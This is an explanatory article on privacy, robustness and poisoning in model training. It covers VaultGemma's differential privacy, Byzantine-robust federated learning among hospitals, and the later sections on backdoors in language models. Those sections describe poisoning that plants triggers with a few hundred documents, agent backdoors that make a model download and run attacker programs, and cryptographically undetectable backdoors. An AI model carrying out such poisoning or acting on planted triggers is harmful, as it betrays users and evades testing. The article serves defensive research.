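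According to Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, VaultGemma was at its release the largest openly available model trained privately from the start. It still seems to be the largest, and Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. Other work from 2026 makes private training more accurate or reduces the computation it needs. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show how to find good training settings on a small private model and use them on a larger one. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) gives a way to choose a mixture of public training data that suits the private data. On mathematical text with ε = 1, the method reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13%.

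Many developers use the cheaper option of applying private training only when they fine-tune an ordinary model on sensitive data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a way for companies to do this with the software used to train VaultGemma. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that this approach leaves the original training data unprotected. Google's technical report makes the same point and warns of a false sense of security.

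Private fine-tuning also works less well than ordinary fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on new articles about AI, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported statements from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it only to 33.8% with ε = 16 and lowered it to 31.6% with ε = 8.

### The lower bound on private averaging

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that large models can't be both private and highly accurate. Training consists largely of averaging lists of numbers that come from users' data, and they quote a theorem on how accurately any private program can do that. Suppose each of N users contributes a list of d numbers with length at most Δ. For every differentially private averaging program, there is some input on which the expected squared error is at least of the order of

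s × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴),

where s depends on ε and δ and never shrinks as the privacy gets stricter.

This is roughly because one user can shift the average by about Δ/N, and the program has to hide a shift in any direction. It therefore adds noise of about that size to each of the d numbers, and the squared noise adds up to d × Δ²/N². Apart from the logarithm, doubling the number of parameters doubles the minimum error, and doubling the number of users cuts it to a quarter.

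El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that Δ typically grows with the square root of d, which makes the bound grow as d²/N². An accurate model would then need far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

VaultGemma is not a counterexample, because it has about 13 protected sequences per parameter, which roughly meets their condition, and it is still well behind ordinary models.

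Their argument has other weaknesses. They prove that a bad input exists, but real training data may be much easier. They reply that averaging is a simple learning problem, so a method that privately solves every learning problem must solve averaging too. That is correct, but a language model has to solve only one problem.

Clipping also keeps Δ at 1 however large the model is. This distorts the average, but training can tolerate some distortion as long as each step still improves the model. With Δ fixed, the noise grows only with the square root of d. In VaultGemma's training, the noise in the average gradient has a total length of about 0.04, compared with at most 1 for the average itself. With a trillion parameters and the same batch size, it would be about 1.2. As a rough estimate, Google would need batches and a training set about 32 times as large to get back to 0.04 at the same ε. The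 training set would then have about 400 trillion tokens, which is far fewer than the theorem seems to require if Δ grows with the model.

Noise larger than the gradient doesn't necessarily ruin training. Wang and colleagues explain that gradients are concentrated in a few directions while the noise is spread over all of them, so relatively little of the noise interferes with what the model is learning. However, they show that under the usual rule for adjusting the step size, the useful part of each step shrinks as a model's layers get wider.

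So the theorem doesn't rule out useful private models, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues seem to be right that size makes privacy harder. Both examples above from McKenna and colleagues work out to about one parameter per person. Two examples based on small models don't establish a general rule, and nobody has trained a private model large enough to test it.

### Secrets that appear more than once

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also think the guarantee is too weak. A guarantee that protects single records weakens quickly when a secret appears in several of them. With ε = 3 and five appearances, the factor e³ applies five times, which gives e¹⁵, or more than 3 million. An observer who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the secret was in the data could become 77% sure. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, but they say the guarantee still weakens quickly with repetition. They also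 object that companies choose very large values of ε, such as 14 in Apple's iOS 10.

This objection applies to VaultGemma. Google drew more heavily on its better sources, so a document could enter the training set up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so seven copies at ε = 2 give a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

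Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting individual sequences has limits, because VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that appears in many of them. They write that it "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one. An ε of 2 is too weak a guarantee to prove this, but tests support it. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it didn't reproduce the next 50 in any of them, even approximately.

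*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test with 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. Private training therefore removed less than a third of the memorization of these repeated passages, which is consistent with the guarantee because it is weak for repeated text. In 200 further prompts that asked for contact details, VaultGemma twice gave information that matched a real person, though Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that it came from the training data.

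The standard reply is to protect whole users. The training program treats everything a person wrote as one record and clips that person's total contribution, so the protection doesn't depend on how often they repeat a secret. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this definition. Sinha and McKenna say it would be the better choice wherever the trainer knows which data belong to whom, but nobody knows this for most web pages.

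Protecting each user instead of each sequence also means that each protected record is hidden among far fewer others. VaultGemma's guarantee relies on about 13 billion sequences, and there are only about 8 billion people.

Even when differential privacy covers all the data a person contributes, it doesn't cover what other people write about that person. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the examples of parents who discuss their child's problems by email and an employee who leaks a company's secrets. Genetic data have the same problem. Investigators identified the Golden State Killer from DNA evidence without having his DNA on record. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* reports an experiment that protected all of each user's data in a collection of Enron emails. The experiment left out received and forwarded messages, because data with several authors need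 more complex treatment. In a real mailbox, those are the messages most likely to contain other people's secrets.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to prevent this. It is meant to ensure that contributing their own data adds little to what others can learn about people. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, insurers may charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part. This is a fair defence of the definition, but differential privacy still doesn't protect the child whose parents wrote the emails.

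El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest treating privacy as a collective problem, and point to correlated differential privacy, a variant that accounts for links between people's data. This could work for a family. But hiding information takes more noise when more people have written it down, and a rumour that thousands of people repeat looks the same in the training data as any well-known fact.

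## Hospitals training a shared model when some participants are malicious

Google held all of VaultGemma's training data, so it could add the privacy noise itself. Hospitals that want to build a model together, for example to find tumours in scans, often can't give their patients' records to anyone, but they can use federated learning. A central server sends the current model to n hospitals. Each hospital calculates a gradient from its own m records and sends it back. The server then averages the gradients, updates the model and starts another round.

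Attacks can come from the hospitals or from the server. Up to f of the hospitals may be malicious, meaning they can send the server anything, coordinate with each other and choose their messages after seeing everyone else's. The technical literature calls such participants "Byzantine", a term that also covers honest hospitals with broken software or corrupted data. The server isn't told which hospitals are malicious. The server follows the protocol, but the people who run it may study the gradients to learn about patients, and a gradient sometimes contains enough information to reconstruct a record.

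Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, define a guarantee that covers both robustness and privacy. Whatever the malicious hospitals do, the final model's average loss (the measure of error that training tries to minimize) on the honest hospitals' records must be within ρ of the lowest possible. Everything an honest hospital sends must also be (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to its records.

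Both parts are information-theoretic. The first concerns an average, so it doesn't rule out a model that behaves badly only on rare inputs. It also assumes that the server follows the protocol, because a malicious server could ignore the hospitals and publish any model.

### From averages to robust aggregation

As with the weather stations, a single attacker can move a plain average to any value. The attacker can steer the model anywhere by doing this for every parameter in every round. Rejecting extremely large values isn't enough. Yin and colleagues found that moderate values, which are hard to detect, can still significantly reduce accuracy.

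Robust aggregation replaces the average of the hospitals' values with a statistic that a minority of hospitals can't move far. The simplest version takes the median for each parameter. Another version, the trimmed mean, discards the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Both require little more than sorting, so they take little compute even for large models. Yin and colleagues proved that when all the machines' data come from the same distribution, the trimmed mean's error is within constant and logarithmic factors of their lower bound for joint training.

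Both methods are weak because they process each parameter separately. An attacker can send a gradient that is off by only 0.01 in each of a million parameters. No single number looks odd, but the total error has length 10. If the honest hospitals add privacy noise to every parameter, the attacker can hide even larger errors.

Allouah and colleagues designed smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) for this problem. The server considers every possible set of n − f hospitals and measures the variance of each set's gradients in the direction where they differ most. It then averages the gradients from the set with the smallest such variance. Malicious gradients that all push the same harmful way stand out in that direction, even if every individual number looks normal.

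The squared distance between SMEA's output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest gradients' largest variance in any one direction, where

κ = (4f/(n − f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

With 100 hospitals and ten attackers, κ is about 0.56. The median and the trimmed mean have similar guarantees, but these depend on the total variance over all directions. In a model with d parameters, the total can be d times the largest variance in any single direction.

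SMEA is very slow because the number of sets it must check grows very quickly with the number of hospitals and attackers. With ten hospitals, three of them attackers, it checks 120 sets in each round. With a hundred hospitals, ten of them attackers, it checks about 17 trillion, and the work for each set can grow with the cube of the number of parameters. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) used SMEA in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* and had to limit their experiments to seven participants.

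*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) largely solved this problem with a method called CAF. CAF starts by giving every gradient the same weight. It then finds the direction of greatest spread, reduces the weight of the gradients that lie far out in that direction, and repeats with the new weights. Each pass eliminates at least one gradient, so CAF finishes within 2f passes. Its κ is only 1.5 times SMEA's.

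### Why attackers must be a minority

No method can limit the error once half of the hospitals may be malicious. If five of ten hospitals send 0 and the other five send 1,000, any output is at least 500 away from what one of the groups sent, and that group may be the honest one. An attacker can make the error as large as they like by sending a larger number instead of 1,000.

This happens even when the honest hospitals agree perfectly with each other. All the guarantees here therefore assume f is less than n/2. Mathematics can't ensure that this assumption holds, so somebody has to check who is allowed to join.

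### The limit set by differences between hospitals

Data differ even among honest hospitals. One may treat mostly children, and another may use older scanners. These differences, called heterogeneity, limit the shared model's accuracy even when attackers are a small minority.

Suppose the server receives seven values of −1 and three of +1, and it is known that up to three hospitals may be malicious. At least two explanations fit these values.

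| Malicious hospitals | Honest values | Honest average |
|---|---|---|
| The three at +1 | Seven at −1 | −1 |
| Three of those at −1 | Four at −1, three at +1 | −1/7 |

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The two honest averages are 6/7 apart, so every answer is at least 3/7 away from one of them. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 6/7.

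The best answer is −4/7, which is wrong by 3/7 in both cases. The median and the trimmed mean both give −1, which is right in the first case and wrong by 6/7 in the second. In the second case, the server has in effect thrown out three honest hospitals because their patients are unusual, and those patients may get a worse model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove more generally that if the honest values can be anywhere between −Δ and Δ, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than fΔ/(n − f). Neither faster computers nor more data per hospital can lower this limit, because it holds even if each of the ten values is the exact average of a million records. Only outside information would help, such as an audit of some of the hospitals or test records that everybody trusts.

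### What privacy adds to the cost

To protect patients from a curious server, each hospital clips its gradients, as in VaultGemma's training, and adds noise before sending them. Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any algorithm that is both private and robust, ρ is at least of the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)G².

In the formula, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of hospitals, m is the number of records at each, f is the largest number of malicious hospitals, and ε is the privacy limit for one record. G measures heterogeneity as an upper limit on the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest hospital's gradient and the honest average. G would be zero in the first case above and about 0.99 in the second. The formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms.

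The table gives an example with ten hospitals, three of them malicious, a small model with 1,000 parameters, ε = 0.01 and G = 1. The constants are missing, so the numbers show only how the terms change.

| Term | Source of the error | 10,000 records each | 100,000 records each |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/(ε²nm²) | Privacy alone | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| (f/n)/(ε²m²) | Privacy and robustness together | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 |
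| (f/n)G² | Robustness alone | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With ten times as many records, the first two terms become a hundred times smaller, but the third doesn't change. A consortium with plenty of data can therefore tolerate the privacy noise, but the damage from attackers still depends on how many there are and how much the honest hospitals differ.

The middle term is the "trilemma" in the paper's title. It exists because a robust algorithm has to be accurate for every possible set of honest hospitals. Allouah and colleagues show that its output must then reveal any one hospital's average fairly closely, which differential privacy is meant to prevent. If the server uses SMEA or something as good, the middle term is only f/d times the first, so with three attackers and a million parameters it adds three millionths to the error caused by privacy. The guarantees for the median and similar methods have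 another factor of d in the middle term, which makes it f times the first term.

The proof requires a very small ε, at most

1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))).

For ten hospitals with 10,000 records each, this is about 0.018, less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's ε. The theorem restricts δ and covers only algorithms whose error is below a certain threshold. A slightly weaker bound, in which the first term is smaller by a logarithmic factor, holds without these conditions. The bound is also for worst-case data, and real hospital data may be easier.

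Their algorithm, which uses SMEA, matches the lower bound to within a logarithmic factor when the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped with a single minimum, as in some forms of logistic regression. For neural networks, whose losses are more complicated, the proof shows only that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) proposes another algorithm with both kinds of protection, whose proof needs fewer unrealistic assumptions.

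### Hospitals that trust the server

If the hospitals trust the server, privacy and robustness help each other, because both require that changing a few records has little effect on the result.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to turn a robust method into a private one. The server scores each possible answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust method to give roughly that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the score rises. One patient's record can change a score by at most 1, so it has little effect on the choice. The result is also accurate, because a robust method's answer stays near the truth when only a few records change.

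Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, proved a result in the other direction, that a private method can also resist corrupted data. Suppose a private method with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 gives a bad answer once in a million runs, and an attacker then corrupts 50 of its records. Each changed record can multiply the probability of a bad answer by at most e^0.1, so 50 of them can multiply it by at most e⁵, or about 148. The method still fails at most once in about 6,700 runs. This works only if the method almost never fails on clean data and δ is zero or far smaller than the values people normally use.

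These results don't contradict the trilemma, because the noise is added at a different point. A trusted server can compare clean data, discard the outliers and then add noise once. A curious server receives data that are already noisy, so it has more trouble telling an attacker from an honest hospital. The results also don't remove the limit that heterogeneity imposes, since they mostly assume the honest records all come from the same source. Hopkins and colleagues add that even under that assumption, the link holds only for "nice enough" problems.

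Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied a trusted server and participants whose data differ. They protect each participant's whole contribution, because a specialized hospital's records resemble each other and may identify the hospital even if each record is protected separately. In their lower bound, if f of the n participants are malicious, the error due to privacy is only about 1 + f/n times what it would be when training on the honest participants alone, a factor that is always below 1.5. There is also an error term of (f/n)G², where G measures how much the participants' data differ. Protecting whole contributions also means that the error due to privacy shrinks only with more hospitals, not with more records per hospital.

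The constants are less favourable than the formula suggests. With 250 malicious participants out of 1,000, as in the experiments, the privacy proof requires five times the noise variance it would need without attackers. The experiments covered four kinds of attack on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), and each participant had pictures from only two of the ten categories. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate of the robust methods, and most of the others learned little.

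Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should trust the server. Xiang and colleagues argue that in healthcare it is a trusted intermediary that can be held legally accountable, but the 2023 trilemma paper argues that healthcare data need protection at every stage of training. Legal accountability provides the kind of security Lampson describes, which depends on catching and punishing offenders. That may deter the server's staff, but not a foreign intruder who breaks into the one machine that receives every hospital's gradients.

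### Noise that cancels out

Hospitals can also get much of the benefit of a trusted server without having one. In Allouah and colleagues' 2025 method, CafCor, every pair of participants first agrees on a secret random number, which both use to generate the same noise. In each round, one adds this noise to its gradient and the other subtracts it. The server receives only very noisy gradients, but most of the noise cancels out when it combines them. The noise that honest participants share with malicious ones may not cancel, because the malicious ones may not add or subtract it as agreed.

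With 100 participants, five of them malicious, the error due to privacy is about six times what it would be with a trusted server, ignoring constant factors. Without the shared secrets, it would be about 100 times the trusted-server error. The sixfold figure assumes that the server uses CAF. If it uses the trimmed mean instead, the proven error is no better than without shared secrets.

In the experiments, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST with five malicious participants out of 100. Ordinary private training with a trusted server and no attackers did equally well. Without a trusted server or shared secrets, training struggled to get above 30%, even with no attackers. When the malicious participants gave all their secrets to the server and CafCor added more noise to compensate, accuracy on MNIST fell by eight percentage points.

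These numbers are less impressive than they look, because ordinary training gets about 99% on MNIST and the honest participants in this test all had similar data. The privacy guarantee is also almost meaningless, even considering that it covers a participant's entire dataset, which is much harder to protect than one record. The MNIST test with five attackers used ε = 27.8, which allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of more than a trillion.

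CafCor also gives up part of the information-theoretic guarantee. The participants agree on their secrets through encrypted messages, so someone who recorded those messages and later broke the encryption could remove most of the noise.

The 2025 experiments seem to contradict Xiang and colleagues' results on the trimmed mean. In a test with 15 participants, five of them malicious, CAF reached about 90% accuracy against one attack, while the trimmed mean and the median reached little more than 50% at best. The likely explanation is again the order of the steps. Xiang and colleagues add noise after trimming, whereas CafCor adds it before the server compares the gradients. Xiang and colleagues also had far more participants, which reduces the noise each one needs. So a method that takes little computation may be good enough for a large group with a trusted server, while a small group that distrusts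 its server needs something like CAF.

Little of this evidence comes from medicine. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which comes closer than most, combines privacy noise with the trimmed mean in a simulation of fraud detection and clinical risk scoring, where the cases that matter are rare. But a simulation can't show how much data differ between real hospitals, and G depends on that difference.

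### Accuracy on new patients

The lower bound above concerns how well the model fits its training records. Its error on new patients also depends on the generalization gap, which is its loss on new cases minus its loss on the training records. Boudou and colleagues found that with malicious participants and a curious server, this gap first widens and then narrows as privacy noise increases.

The reason is a two-stage attack. The malicious participants first watch the honest gradients to work out whether a certain record is in the training data. They then send different gradients depending on the answer. This makes the model depend heavily on that record, so it generalizes badly. A little noise helps the attackers because it spreads out the honest gradients, so a false one can differ more from them without standing out. With enough noise, the attackers can no longer tell whether the record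 is there, and the attack fails.

In experiments with seven participants, one of them malicious, the gap rose and then fell as the theory predicts, on both synthetic data and MNIST. A small neural network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, but it was harder to interpret.

Closing the generalization gap with noise does not resolve the trilemma, because the noise also makes the model fit its training data less well. A model that has learned nothing has no gap, since it does equally badly on old and new patients. Boudou and colleagues add that the values of ε people use in practice usually fall in the range where more noise widens the gap.

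### Does the argument extend to large AI models?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the heterogeneity argument to language models and other large AI models, with millions of internet users in place of the hospitals. These users normally submit text rather than gradients. The paper cites a proof that, in linear and logistic regression, an attacker can do about as much damage with poisoned data as with any malicious gradient. Nobody has shown this for large neural networks.

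They assume, as in their privacy argument, that the maximum gradient length Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters. They calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, the squared error can't be reduced below about a million.

This number is large mostly because of its units. A squared error of a million is an error of length 1,000. Under the same assumption, a user's gradient can have a length of a million, so the unavoidable error is a thousandth of the largest gradient's length, or about f/N, where N is the number of users. This ratio is the same for a model with one parameter as for a model with a trillion. If the server clips every gradient to length 1, the theorem's minimum error is about 0.001, however large the model is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that large models are more vulnerable than small ones.

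Comparing the error with the honest average, instead of with one user's gradient, supports their conclusion better. If users' gradients point in many different directions, their average is much shorter than any one of them. If it is a thousand times shorter, one malicious user in a thousand could cancel it completely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a reason to expect this scatter. Each user supplies very little data compared with the number of parameters, so gradients can differ widely by chance even if the users all write alike.

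Size could matter in that case, but CAF and SMEA also work best when differences are due to chance. When there are far more parameters than users, their guarantees for the squared error are better than the trimmed mean's by a factor of roughly the number of users. However, they require a prohibitive amount of computation. With a trillion parameters and a billion users, a million of them malicious, even the fast version of CAF would need more than 10²⁸ operations for a single training step. Systematic differences are even harder to handle. People honestly disagree about how to complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is", and no aggregation method can distinguish an unusual opinion from a planted one.

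Their most convincing argument is that assuming one malicious user in a thousand is probably far too optimistic for social media data, since Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. They warn that AI-generated accounts may soon make it unsafe to assume that attackers are a minority, and without that assumption no guarantee of this kind is possible. They propose certifying data providers, for example by giving each person one verifiable digital identity. A group of ten hospitals can verify its members with a few phone calls, but a company that collects text from the open web usually doesn't know who wrote it.

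## Poisoned web data and backdoors that testing cannot find

Poisoning means corrupting training data to change the trained model. Anyone who can publish a web page can try it on a language model, because developers train these models on huge amounts of web text written by strangers. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor.

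### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a large model, that is far more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest poisoning experiment up to then, in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption.

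The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each setting, 72 in all. The backdoor caused a model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger phrase appeared.

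The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. This dilution didn't protect it, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a separate test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

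The researchers did plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, but only by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which is harder for outsiders to reach. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

### Harmful backdoors and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful backdoor can survive post-training. They used about 500,000 documents to poison 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

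| Parameters | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger is more worrying because it can occur on the victim's computer without further action by the attacker. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest model) and never ran the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks.

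The figure of 250 documents has not held for this kind of attack. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. With 50,000 it worked on 0.8%, so the difference is probably noise. A success rate of about 1% might satisfy an attacker who can reach thousands of users, but it is much less reliable than the 2025 attack that made models produce gibberish.

Poisoned text also has to get into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted on other people's web pages would do so. Of about 182,000 pages in a standard web collection, 3.4% had a comment section. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual language and quality filters. Multiplying these rates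 gives a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated commenting.

That estimate may be too low, because the simulated comments averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At the same rate, an attacker would need nearly 400 million attempts to match the half a million documents in the agent experiment.

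The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Attack success rose with size in the agent experiment. But when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, instruction training removed more of it from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Perhaps later training easily changes a general preference but seldom affects a rule about a rare situation. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison depends on both model size and how far training has progressed. The near-constant number is therefore best treated as a finding about one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

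### Why a limit on the poisoned share promises little

A guarantee that at most 0.001% of the training text is poisoned would still allow about 1,500 poisoned documents for the 13-billion-parameter model, six times as many as the gibberish attack needs. For a training set as large as VaultGemma's, with about 13 trillion tokens, it would allow about 77,000. Keeping that number below 250 would require limiting poison to about three tokens in every 100 million. No filter is likely to do that, especially since the most effective poison in the agent experiment read like ordinary technical writing.

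This is consistent with the theorems about hospitals, where the damage depends on the share of malicious participants. Those theorems bound a model's average error, which a backdoor hardly affects.

Differential privacy doesn't help much either, because its protection weakens with every extra record. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, the guarantee allows 250 records to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to e⁵⁰⁰, so it sets no useful limit.

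### Backdoors planted by the trainer

Whoever trains a model controls the whole training process, not just the small part of the data that a poisoner controls. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company could secretly keep a key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few insignificant details, and it could sell those changes as a service.

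The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but it can't rule out the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this result, which differ in what the tester can see.

| | Tester can only ask questions | Tester can inspect everything |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | The model's answers to any inputs the tester chooses | The model's full description, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
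| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | Nobody can feasibly forge digital signatures | Certain lattice problems are hard (first kind), or finding a planted clique is hard (second kind) |
| What the tester can't do | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Tell a backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing |

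Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in grids with many dimensions, and much quantum-resistant encryption relies on them. A planted clique is like a group of mutual friends that somebody has hidden in an otherwise random social network.

Both proofs show that a successful tester could also break the cryptography. In the first version, the model behaves abnormally only on inputs that carry the equivalent of a valid digital signature. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. In the second version, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but its supposedly random numbers contain a hidden pattern. A tester who could distinguish them from truly random numbers would have solved the lattice or clique problem.

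The guarantee that testing cannot find these backdoors is computational, and it protects the attacker. A fast way to solve lattice problems would break the encryption based on them, but it could also let testers start to find backdoors that rely on the same problems being hard.

The second version doesn't cover large language models, so it doesn't prove that a backdoor in one could stay hidden under full inspection. The first version, however, is general enough to worry any customer who can only send queries.

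Some obvious remedies fail. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive if the bank trains the model a little further on its own data. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, works if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes are, but a company that knows the noise level can design its backdoor to need larger changes. A malicious trainer can also train the model to mislabel a chosen picture and everything near it, so that the certified radius is valid but the label is wrong.

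An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and had a rule the defender could not learn.

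Kaneko's theorem limits what poisoners can do, but the defender needs examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. The theorem is most useful after an incident, when investigators have seen the backdoor triggered and want to block every variant of the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors nobody has detected to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

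The idea comes from older work on unreliable programs. Suppose an addition program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, including 2 + 3. Instead of asking for 2 + 3, the user picks a random number u, asks for 2 + u and 3 − u, and then has the program add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly 5.

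The same approach works for a prediction model if the correct answer is close to a linear function of n input values. To get a safe prediction for one input, the buyer picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates. Each of the two is a typical input on its own, so a model that is accurate on average is probably accurate on both. The buyer repeats this several times and takes the median.

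This needs no training data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, it loses accuracy because extrapolation magnifies errors by a factor on the order of n. With 100 input values, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on nearly all ordinary inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2.

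A different method produces a whole clean model. It works for "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs, which combine a limited number of patterns that each carry substantial weight. Many shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy. The buyer queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trustworthy data. The attacker can't influence the list of patterns without making the suspect model noticeably inaccurate, so the clean model is practically the same whether or not the suspect model has a backdoor.

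Goldwasser and colleagues make only assumptions about the suspect model that the buyer can check. But they also assume that the correct answers have one of these simple forms and that the buyer knows how ordinary inputs are distributed. Photographs and language probably don't meet these conditions. A buyer whose problem is nearly linear can often train a model cheaply without outside help, so for now the results matter more as proof that a backdoor can be removed without being detected than as a practical defense.

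### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Other defences limit what poisoned data can do, provided the trainer is honest. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing an example affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

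If the winning label gets 150 of 250 votes and the runner-up gets 60, the attacker must change at least 45 votes to overturn the result. Apart from ties, the answer is therefore safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

insertions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion. The guarantee is information-theoretic and makes no assumption about what the poisoned examples contain. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

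Each model trains on only a fraction of the data, which reduces accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the task. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions, nearly 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, they could certify half against only nine, or about 0.02%. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn from all the images, and the guarantees improve to over 600 changed labels on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on MNIST was then over 93%, compared with about 99% for ordinary training. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan.

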